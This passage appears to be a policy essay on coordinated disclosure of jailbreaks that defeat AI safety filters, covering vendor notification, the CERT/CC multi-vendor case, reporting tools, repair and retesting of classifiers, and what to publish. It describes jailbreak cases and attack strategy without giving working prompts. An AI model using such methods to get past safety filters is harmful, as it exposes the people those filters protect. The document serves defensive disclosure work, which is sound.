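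If nobody answers within two weeks, the finder should try another route, since Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days under its general bug bounty and the NCSC's sample policy allows five. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention. A finder without such contacts can write to a researcher who has published on the filter, or to the company's security address, explaining that nobody replied from the safety address.

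If no person has replied after about a month, the finder can reasonably take the case to CERT/CC, which can approach the vendor and has its own deadline for publication. If the weakness could help someone cause mass harm, the finder shouldn't wait that long, and should also contact a government body that tests these models, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain. The finder should keep a dated record of all messages, including automated replies. If CERT/CC gets no answer either, the finder can say publicly that the weakness exists and that the vendor did not respond, while keeping the method private.

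## Coordinating the repair across vendors and testing it

A report to one developer is not enough if the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. The first company to announce that it has repaired its filter also tells attackers what to try on the other companies' models. Even if it doesn't publish the prompt, a description of what it now blocks may be enough of a hint.

Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and the companies need 5, 10, 14, 30 and 60 days to repair it. Suppose also that attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding it on their own. If each day on which attackers can use it on one model counts as one day of exposure, the model used earlier for software gives these totals:

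| When attackers learn the method from an announcement | Total exposure across the five models, in days |
|---|---|
| Day 5, when the fastest company announces its repair | 95 |
| Day 45, with the slowest company still unrepaired | 29 |
| Day 60, when all five have finished | 21 |
| Day 45, with the slowest company hurrying to finish by then | 14 |

A fixed date does the least harm if the slowest company meets it. If that company misses the date, waiting for every company would have done somewhat less harm, but a company has little reason to hurry if it knows the others will wait.

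The fastest company's model is safe from day 5 onward in every row, so the company may be tempted to announce early. But its customers are not much safer, because attackers can still use any model that hasn't been fixed against them.

Attackers can already choose models with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tested four models under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but that an attacker could reliably jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Models that held up in this test may still be breakable, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.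 FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so a slower company could copy them rather than invent its own.

### What a coordinator does

A coordinator first confirms the weakness on each system, because finders often test only one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the university institute that runs CERT/CC, explains that someone may spot a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors, or the companies that build products on their models, share it. The coordinator therefore sends the same requests to every model likely to be affected and to the main products built on those models, because a product may have its own filter.

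The coordinator then notifies all the affected vendors on the same day and gives them the same information and publication date. During the embargo, it asks each vendor for a statement on whether the weakness affects its systems, what it has changed and what users should do. When the embargo ends, it publishes one advisory for all the vendors. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the vendors and the person who reported the weakness disclose simultaneously. If the details leak, the coordinator has to bring the date forward for everyone.

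It is hard to confirm the weakness in every service and still notify all the vendors promptly. Testing eight services properly takes time that the vendors whose models the finder has already broken could spend on repairs. But if the coordinator notifies those vendors immediately and adds others later, the others have less time before publication.

### VU#667211, March and April 2025

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) faced this problem in case VU#667211. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' chatbots. Its public advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. Both could get the models to help with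 drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malicious code.

CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. Its entries for the vendors show who had been told, when, and who had answered:

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
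| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | – |

The vendors did not all learn of the weaknesses at the same time. X had about a third as much time as OpenAI, and the note does not explain why. CERT/CC may have discovered only later that Grok was vulnerable, or had trouble finding someone to contact. More strangely, the note lists Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft. Microsoft may have heard some other way, but a Copilot customer could not tell from the note whether it had.

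Only DeepSeek provided a statement, and it shows how badly the categories of software security fit jailbreaks. Its entry for the first jailbreak is marked "Not Affected", although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The company had concluded that the internal settings its model seemed to reveal were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. "Not Affected" apparently meant that DeepSeek didn't consider the jailbreak a vulnerability, but a reader who saw only the label could easily conclude that the jailbreak had failed.

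The note says that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But it also says that the CERT Coordination Center had received no statement from six of the seven vendors with entries. Some of those six may have made changes and mentioned them informally. The note does not say which services were repaired, when, or whether anyone tested the repairs.

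CERT/CC produced a single public record of a weakness that eight services shared, credited both finders, and gave most vendors slightly more than its usual 45 days. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their spread across so many systems made an attack more likely. It was less successful at finding out what the vendors had done. Six large companies did not answer, and apparently accepted having that recorded publicly, which is all a coordinator can do when a company does not respond.

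### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

Most finders never contact a coordinator. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap*, McIlvenny says that reports often go to a single vendor. A finder could contact each company separately, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

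The survey by Longpre and colleagues shows why coordinating a repair takes so long. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only 3 allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

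*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called for a central body to route standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, which its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is a lighter version of that idea. It is a web form with up to thirty fields, six of them compulsory. Early answers determine which later questions appear, so someone reporting a flaw that couldn't help a malicious person isn't asked about attackers.

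The form then produces a report that the recipients' software can read and sort automatically. FLARE-AI uses the model named in the report to list possible recipients, including developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses among them, and the system is designed to send the report through each recipient's own software or official email address. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves, without giving a name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

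This convenience carries a risk for weaknesses in safety filters, because some of the possible recipients are public databases of AI incidents. A finder who accepts the whole suggested list might send them details that should stay private until vendors fix the weakness. The list also depends on which models the finder names. Someone who has tested only Claude may not alert Google, even if the same jailbreak works on Gemini.

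The link to CERT/CC helps with that second problem. FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security response team review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with developers, vendors and companies that have built the model into their products. McIlvenny says they will be able to examine a flaw across platforms, issue CVE numbers and publish notes like VU#667211. It is less clear whether many jailbreaks will qualify for a CVE number, given how the CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability.

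Much of this was still a plan in July. Zhu and colleagues reported that only a few organisations were receiving reports directly. For the rest, the demonstration produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the developers clarify confusing terms and add missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work. They also warn that large companies could benefit more than small ones, because connecting a company's systems to machine-readable reports takes engineers.

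### The developers' private channel

Large developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, while CERT/CC was handling the two jailbreaks, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers. Participation is voluntary.

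The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six members sharing information as of May 2026: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their filters, test their own models or detect misuse. In its *Progress Update*, the forum says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the information has helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how soon a warning leads to a repair.

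A channel like this could speed up repairs considerably. A finder's report describes a method and a few results, but another developer can privately share hundreds of examples and explain which repair worked. The forum has set up legal arrangements to avoid breaching competition law.

The agreement, however, would have connected the makers of only five of the eight services in VU#667211, leaving out DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but had not announced any by May. The agreement also focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it probably would not cover a filter that misses encouragement of self-harm in Hausa.

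Members may also withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses value if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. It therefore recommends that taking part should not create a legal duty to report to the authorities. That would encourage candour between companies, but it could also mean that six competitors know about a serious jailbreak while no government does. The forum says it is looking into appropriate sharing with governments. Its published descriptions don't mention a common embargo or a public advisory when one ends.

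### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over the whole process. It would accept reports all year from people whose identities it had checked, and grade the reports on one scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Developers could train their classifiers on shared examples that the clearinghouse kept on secure servers. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contributed to, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

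Nobody outside the companies can currently compare their repair times. A public table of those times would put more pressure on a slow vendor than a note saying only that no statement arrived.

In July 2026, the US government launched a similar body for ordinary software, Gold Eagle, to serve as a clearinghouse for the large number of vulnerabilities that AI models are finding. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and it discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that Gold Eagle could cope.

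Disclosure expert Katie Moussouris said that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. FLARE-AI sends its reports to the same platform, so jailbreaks could end up in the same queue. If anyone can copy and paste a jailbreak, waiting a month to tell the vendors would cancel most of the benefit of coordination. A finder with an urgent case should therefore contact the main vendors as well as the coordinator.

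Moussouris also called a central store of unrepaired vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries". A store of jailbreaks would be at least as tempting, because an attacker could use many of them without writing any code. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and it is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no reports. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk by passing prompts to the vendors, deleting its own copies and keeping only descriptions and test results. But then it could not host the shared training examples that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

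Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard expected most people to keep reporting to the vendor or maintainer first. That is a bigger obstacle to a clearinghouse for software, where thousands of projects need to receive reports, than to one for frontier AI. Agreements with ten AI companies would cover most of the important hosted models. But if two or three of the ten declined to join, attackers would know to target their models.

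Trust could be harder to establish. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors had worked with CERT/CC for decades and had no such relationship with the Treasury. An AI clearinghouse that depended on developers for its bounty fund would have to show that it could still publish unwelcome figures about them. Identity checks would also deter finders who want to remain anonymous. The checks may be justified for reports involving biological weapons, where the clearinghouse would be handling dangerous answers, but they are harder to justify for a report that a filter wrongly blocks questions in Somali.

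Moussouris saw value in an organisation that checked findings, removed duplicates and sent repairs to everyone affected, if it did this well. That suggests starting small, with jailbreaks that work on several vendors' models and could help someone cause serious harm. CERT/CC could do this now with a few more specialists. A clearinghouse with its own grading and payments could follow once developers had shown that they would respond to reports.

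### Copies that no repair can reach

Everything so far assumes that the vendor can change the model or the filter around it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded. The developer usually has no list of those people, so neither the developer nor a coordinator can warn them all privately.

Some of those people run services and can still protect their users. A company that uses an open-weight model in a homework app can put a separate classifier in front of the model or switch to an improved version. The coordinator should notify the largest of these companies, along with the platforms that distribute the model, and base the length of the embargo on how long they need to add protection. FLARE-AI can send reports to such platforms, and Hugging Face, the best-known of them, helped develop it. FLARE-AI does not yet trace flaws through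 adapted versions of a model, which Longpre and colleagues list as future work.

Once those companies have had a chance to repair the weakness, there is little reason to delay a public warning. Everyone else who runs the model will hear about the weakness only if someone announces it. An attacker with a private copy can already remove the filter, so they gain little from the announcement.

If a jailbreak for an open-weight model also works on hosted models, the method should stay private until the hosted models' vendors have made their repairs, even though the open-weight copies are beyond repair. Publishing it earlier would expose the hosted models. An attacker can practise on a downloaded model as often as necessary, without being monitored or risking an account, and then use the result on a hosted one. A warning to users of the open-weight model can go out sooner if it does not reveal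 the method.

Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it warns developers before publishing a vulnerability only if certain conditions are met, including that a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. A new version of an open-weight model might count as a fix, but only for people who install it.

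### The repairs a vendor can make

For a hosted model, retraining a classifier is often the quickest repair. Engineers collect examples of the jailbreak, add harmless requests that resemble them and train the classifier to separate the two. The main model stays the same, so they don't have to recheck its ability to write code or translate. But the classifier may learn to block anything that looks like the examples, such as a novelist's dialogue or a security course's exercises.

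Further refusal training changes the model itself. It takes longer because training a model to decline one kind of request can affect its other answers, and the vendor has to test for that. It has an important advantage for open-weight models because each new copy includes the improvement, whereas people who download a model can leave out a separate classifier. Determined attackers can still undo the training.

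In account monitoring, the vendor searches its records of past requests for signs of the jailbreak and warns, restricts or bans the accounts that used it. Monitoring can't take back an answer the attacker already has, and a banned attacker may open another account. But the search can show whether anyone was using the weakness before the report. Vendors can often start monitoring within hours, while engineers work on a better repair.

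Withdrawal is the most complete repair and the most disruptive. A vendor can switch off the model, a single feature or one access route, or limit any of these to vetted users. Everyone else then loses the service, as customers of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Withdrawing an open-weight model only stops new downloads from the official page.

A sensible vendor combines these measures. It might begin monitoring on the first day, restrict the affected feature if the weakness is severe, deploy a retrained classifier the following week, and include the examples in refusal training for its next model. When several vendors are involved, the advisory should list which of these steps each has taken, because "repaired" could mean any of them.

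### Weeks or years

Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. If true, this would make embargoes of a month or two nearly pointless. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and their claim has some experimental support.

Peng and colleagues tested a method of this kind in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave it one example of each type of jailbreak, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier cut the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks like the ones it had seen and more than 15-fold for less familiar ones. If the jailbreaks had worked 60% of the time before, the familiar ones would now work less than 0.25% of the time and the less familiar ones less than 4%. A vendor could do much of this work in days.

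The models and attacks in that study are now old, but Anthropic's retraining of a classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, which took weeks, supports the same conclusion. The retraining also made the filter block more harmless requests, so quick repairs can have side effects that a success rate does not measure.

Google is right that the larger problem remains unsolved, but an embargo only has to last until the vendors have blocked the reported class well enough that publishing an account of it does little harm. The evidence suggests that this often takes weeks for a hosted model. A vendor that asks for a year should explain why its case is different.

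### Testing the repair

The vendor should first test the exact input from the report, because if it still gets past the filter, the repair has failed. Blocking that input is only weak evidence that the weakness is fixed, since a classifier could pass this test by memorising one sentence.

The tester next tries variants, which include rewording the original, applying the same method to other requests in the class, and using other languages and longer conversations. The tester repeats these through each product and access route. The finder should keep some variants out of the report so that the vendor can't train on them. When a case affects several vendors, the coordinator could hold this reserve set and run it on every model, which would give comparable results in place of each vendor's own claim.

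Suppose 12 of 40 requests got through before the repair. Afterwards the vendor blocks all 12, so a coordinator who tested only the original requests would record a complete success. But 8 of 100 new variants still work. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is now about 4% to 15%, compared with 18% to 45% before. The repair has clearly helped, but the advisory should call it partial.

The last test requires a large number of harmless requests. Suppose a repair doubles the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. In a test of 1,000 harmless requests, the old filter would block about 5 and the new one about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester using separate samples needs about 4,700 requests for each version. Running the same requests through both versions reduces this number, because the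 tester only has to examine the cases where the two disagree.

A vendor can get such numbers more easily by running the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, recording what it would have blocked, and having people read a sample. This also uses the questions that users actually ask, which may differ from those a tester would invent. The vendor should repeat all three tests whenever it changes the model.

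### What a stricter filter costs its users

Raising a filter's false-positive rate by even half a percentage point can affect many harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If a repair raises the share of harmful requests that the filter catches from 80% to 95%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%, the filter will catch 15 more harmful requests a day and wrongly flag about 5,000 more harmless ones.

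| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The repair stops 15 more harmful requests but also blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 333 for each extra harmful request stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile if the 15 requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they ask for rude jokes. The severity rating should therefore influence how many false positives a vendor accepts, as well as how quickly it acts.

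The vendor can block fewer harmless requests by applying the stricter setting only to requests on the subject in question. If those make up 2% of all requests and include all the harmful ones, the change would block about 100 more harmless requests instead of 5,000. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because filters make more mistakes on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, also makes each mistake less disruptive for the user.

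The 15 extra stops may help less than they seem to if attackers keep trying. An attacker who gets past the filter on 5% of tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, assuming the tries are independent. Before the repair, when 20% of tries got through, the chance was nearly 99%. But 19 blocked requests from one account are much stronger evidence of bad intent than a single blocked request, so a stricter classifier is more useful when the vendor also monitors accounts. Staff still have to review these cases, since a microbiologist doing ordinary work may also trigger the filter repeatedly.

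The average also hides whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are in Hausa and all 5,000 extra false positives fall on them. The overall false-positive rate would still be 1%, but the filter would be blocking at least half of the requests in Hausa. The vendor would see this only if it measured the rate separately for each language.

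## What to publish, and when

After a vendor has repaired a filter and somebody has retested it, the finder, the vendor and any coordinator have to decide what to tell the public. Their options range from saying only that a weakness exists to releasing a program that exploits it.

### Seven levels of detail

The table lists the levels for a hosted model, roughly in order of how much they help an attacker. It assumes the vendor already has the full report, so the defenders are everyone else with a filter to protect, such as other vendors and companies that build products on the model.

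| What becomes public | Defenders gain | Users gain | Attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to test their own filters | Very little | A sign that searching may pay off |
| The systems affected | A chance to add their own checks | A chance to switch or take care | A target |
| The general class | An idea of what to test for | A way to judge whether they are at risk | A starting point, if they are skilled |
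| Aggregate statistics | A measure of progress | A comparison between products | The weakest target |
| Redacted examples | Evidence that the failure is real | A clearer idea of the harm | Clues to the method |
| Working inputs | An exact test | Almost nothing | A method anyone can copy |
| An automated tool | A test they can repeat on every version | Almost nothing | Attacks on a large scale without skill |

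Users get most of the benefit from the first few levels, while attackers gain most when working inputs become public.

The order of publication depends on the weakness. When a filter fails in one language, naming the language practically reveals the method. AI agents that turn published descriptions into working tests have also made it riskier to describe the general class of weakness. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model may need inputs that exploit the weakness to check the classifier it has added, but it can get them privately.

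A finder can publish more later but can't withdraw what is already public. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the chips of several older iPhones, along with working exploit code. It had told Apple first, according to Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026), but no software update can repair the flaw. Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026) reports that a judge in a trade secrets lawsuit ordered the exploit offline the following month. By then it had been public for weeks, and a court order can't delete copies people have already saved. A jailbreaking tool for an open-weight model would present the same problem.

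### What MLCommons published in October 2026

For their jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. A benchmark is harder to handle than a single report because it makes public comparisons between systems, and readers need enough evidence to trust them. They settled on these rules:

| Subject | Public | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Each system | Overall grade, and how much its safety falls under jailbreaks | Its results for each type of harm or attack |
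| Types of harm | Results pooled across all systems | – |
| Types of attack | Results pooled across all systems | The specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
| The AI judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, prompts and decision thresholds |

Besides preventing misuse, keeping the test prompts secret stops developers from training their models to refuse those prompts without improving the filters in general. MLCommons shares the full evidence only with authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations, but a review by someone with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

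Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results by type of harm more out of concern for accuracy than because of danger. They adopted a member's suggestion to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and they couldn't yet calculate satisfactory ones. Their judge makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and each type of harm has just 24 starting prompts. If 6 of 24 independent prompts got through, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would run from about 12% to 45%. A newspaper could easily use such numbers to rank models on child safety, and the ranking might be wrong.

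Once they have margins of error for their results, they plan to treat two of the gravest harms differently. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across systems, because a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each system, because child-safety experts told them these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The distinction is sensible because whether detailed results mainly help attackers or defenders can depend on the harm.

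The present rules serve companies that are choosing a model badly. A company that needs one for a homework app, for example, can't see which of the eight systems did worst on self-harm, so it has to run its own tests. The benchmark's policy gives providers notice and lets some of them decline publication. Providers of these open-weight systems could decline only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

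### Three ethics statements

Researchers who write jailbreak papers usually explain their disclosure choices in an ethics statement, and those choices were very different in three papers from 2026. Owiredu-Ashley (*ADVERSA*, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying any of the three companies. Mukhopadhyay (*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, 2026) notified three developers of image generators before submitting the paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, 2026) notified four developers and shared their templates while the disclosure process was still open.

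| | Owiredu-Ashley | Mukhopadhyay | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers told | None | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Stability AI | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic |
| Repairs when the paper was written | None requested | None confirmed | Process "ongoing" |
| Withheld | Successful prompts and two test objectives | Part of the dataset, the most sensitive images | Specific harmful requests; raw answers are encrypted |
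| Released | Evaluation code and logs | Part of the dataset | Code and reusable templates |
| Main reason given | The class was already known | Speed matters more than full coverage | Defenders need to see the patterns |

Owiredu-Ashley argues that there was no new technical vulnerability to report, because earlier papers had already described the general approach. That is a fair reason to think a paper about the class adds little danger, but a weak reason not to tell the developers, who may believe they fixed the problem long ago. Owiredu-Ashley could have told them in a short email that a known approach still worked on their current models.

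Withholding the exact prompts is easier to defend, since publishing them could help an attacker without adding much to the research. But according to the paper's list of contributions, the release includes the model trained to write such prompts. If so, attackers could use it to generate new working prompts automatically, which could help them more than the withheld prompts would.

Mukhopadhyay prefers a prompt report on three systems to a broader study six months later. That is a good reason to publish a small study, but how much of the data to release with it is a separate question. The paper could have appeared just as quickly with every working input held back until the developers had responded. Waiting for a repair would have done little for existing copies of Stable Diffusion XL, which is open-weight, but the other two systems run on their developers' servers, where a repair would reach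 all users.

It is also unclear what the paper releases. In the limitations section, Mukhopadhyay says that the partial dataset includes all the jailbreak prompts, but according to the ethics statement, the paper describes the altered prompts only in general terms and reserves the full dataset for vetted researchers. A developer needs to know which is right to judge how urgent the problem is. The statement also omits how long before submission the developers learned of the problem.

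Wang and colleagues give the most precise account of notification, saying they sent technical reports on 21 January 2026. They replaced the specific harmful requests in their templates with placeholders, and they describe the result as safe to share. Removing the requests takes out the part least useful to an attacker, who already knows what to ask for and needs the template to get the request past the filter. The repository also includes a script that runs the tests once someone enters an access key, so the repository is close to an automated tool.

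The reason given for sharing is that defenders need to see how the attacks combine known methods. The four developers could have seen this privately, and other defenders could have applied for access. Encrypting the raw answers protects less than it seems to, because people with working templates could produce similar ones.

Telling the developers first and then publishing a limited account is the easiest of the three decisions to justify, but none of the papers follows it completely.

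### What conferences ask of authors

Academic conferences influence these choices because researchers need to publish. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has an unusually specific rule. In recent calls for papers, its organisers say that telling vendors will help protect users in nearly every case. They consider 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable, and longer periods suitable only in exceptional cases. Authors may submit a paper before telling the vendor, but the paper must explain what they have done or plan to do about disclosure.

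Under that rule, the notice Wang and colleagues gave in January would have expired between 7 March and 21 April 2026. Owiredu-Ashley would have had to argue that a known class of jailbreak is one of the rare exceptions.

USENIX Security, another leading conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their code and data by default and to explain anything they withhold. ACM CCS has a similar open-science policy, which Wang and colleagues cite when explaining what they released. Other researchers need these materials to check a result, but the policies can push jailbreak researchers towards publishing a tool when a confidential copy for reviewers would be enough. Wang and colleagues kept their raw answers confidential and gave reviewers a password in the paper's appendix. That works only if nobody circulates a version that still contains the password.

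The main machine-learning conferences rely more on general statements. NeurIPS uses a checklist to ask authors what safeguards they put in place when releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and ICML requires a statement on the work's broader impact. Authors can complete both honestly without contacting a developer. A rule like the IEEE symposium's, with a separate provision for weaknesses that have only a partial fix, would give authors clearer guidance.

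### When an embargo should end

For safety filters, ending the embargo in stages makes more sense than publishing everything on one date, though a single date is convenient. Users need to know about a weakness even if the fix is late, but the method of exploiting it may remain dangerous long after the vendor has done its best.

On the agreed date, the finder or coordinator can announce that the weakness exists, which systems it affects, what users can do, and whether each vendor has repaired it. CERT/CC's 45 days or the 90 days common in software would be a reasonable deadline for this announcement. The description of the class of weakness and the success rates can follow once a retest with new variants shows that the repair holds, and once the remaining vendors have had a fair chance to finish theirs.

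Inputs that bypass the filter should usually stay confidential for longer. Even after they stop working, a skilled attacker may be able to use them to find a variant, and they may work again on a later model. Researchers with a good reason to see them can apply for access. These precautions have little point for minor jailbreaks that add nothing to what attackers already have.

If attackers are already using the weakness, or if someone leaks it, the warning to users should go out immediately. The finder still needn't publish the rest, since that would draw more attention to the weakness.

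### What an unanswered report justifies

A vendor that doesn't reply may have ignored the report, lost it, or quietly repaired the filter, so the finder should run the tests again before publishing. If the original jailbreak and new variants of it no longer work, a general account is fairly safe to publish. The finder should describe the change as an apparent repair, since the vendor hasn't confirmed it.

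If the weakness is still there after the finder has tried other contacts and a coordinator, the finder can fairly publish the name of the system, the kind of harm, and the dates of the report and reminders. Customers can then put pressure on the vendor, and regulators can question it. Barton-Cooper's account of his report to SpaceXAI follows this pattern and leaves out the method.

A vendor's silence doesn't justify publishing the working input, because doing so would mostly endanger people who aren't responsible for that silence. Confirmation from an independent tester would make the complaint more credible without helping attackers.

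### Long delays and paid early access

Finders who can't get a vendor's attention can sell their report to a broker. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces this business to iDefense, which began paying for vulnerabilities in many vendors' products in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative, which followed in 2005. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now does the same for AI through 0DIN, the bug bounty behind the JEF score. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and up to $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters.

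Few AI vendors accept jailbreak reports, so a broker like 0DIN that pays for them and passes them on is useful. But in August 2026 the public could read only about 11% of 0DIN's reports: its *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. Paying customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to the rest. Two entries became public only about 7 and 12 months after disclosure.

Two entries are too few to establish the usual delay, and some of the hidden reports may be recent or concern weaknesses vendors are still fixing. But the promise to customers suggests that long delays are normal for the service. A bank that subscribes can test its own chatbot against the hidden reports, while a small charity that uses the same model may not know there is anything to test. The finder can't warn the charity either, because 0DIN requires its contracted researchers to keep quiet until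 the coordinated publication date.

The arrangement also gives the broker a reason to prefer delay, since early access is worth more when the public has to wait longer. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, Kannan and Telang (2005) compared a software vulnerability broker that pays finders and informs its clients with a public body like CERT/CC. In their model, the unregulated broker almost always did worse for society, because it could profit from leaking information in ways that hurt people who weren't clients. Society did better if the broker didn't leak. Nothing suggests that 0DIN leaks reports deliberately, but the result shows that a broker's effect on society depends heavily on what its clients can see and do.

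An accidental leak becomes more likely as more people read a report. Suppose 100 customers can read it, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 50% over 7 months and 70% over 12. The real numbers are unknown, and leaked test results would be less dangerous than leaked working prompts.

A broker could tell the public more and still keep its business by announcing the affected systems and the kind of harm after 90 days, while continuing to charge for the technical details and the tools. It could also publish the date when the vendor received each hidden report. The public entries are odd by comparison, because the first ten on the August list are all of low severity and most of them describe the technique in enough detail to give a skilled attacker a start.

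### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks of new models, announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not release it. He feared that releasing it would lead to more bans on models. The fear was realistic, since US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

He worries that a ban would hurt the model's legitimate users, whereas most arguments for withholding concern the victims of attacks. Both concerns are reasons to withhold the prompt, but they could lead to different decisions about the announcement, which might itself alarm a government, and about whether to tell the vendor. Somebody worried about attacks would want the vendor to repair the filter, but somebody worried only about bans might be content if nobody else ever found out.

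The public learned only that he claimed to have such a jailbreak. Users couldn't protect themselves, outsiders couldn't check how many kinds of request it worked for, and other vendors had nothing to test. Attackers learned that searching for a similar jailbreak might succeed, which few of them would have doubted.

An earlier dispute is another reason not to take Pliny's July claim on trust. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny claimed in June to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic said his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak. The word "universal" adds to the uncertainty because people define it differently. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Unless a vendor or an independent tester confirms the July claim, it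 rests only on Pliny's word.

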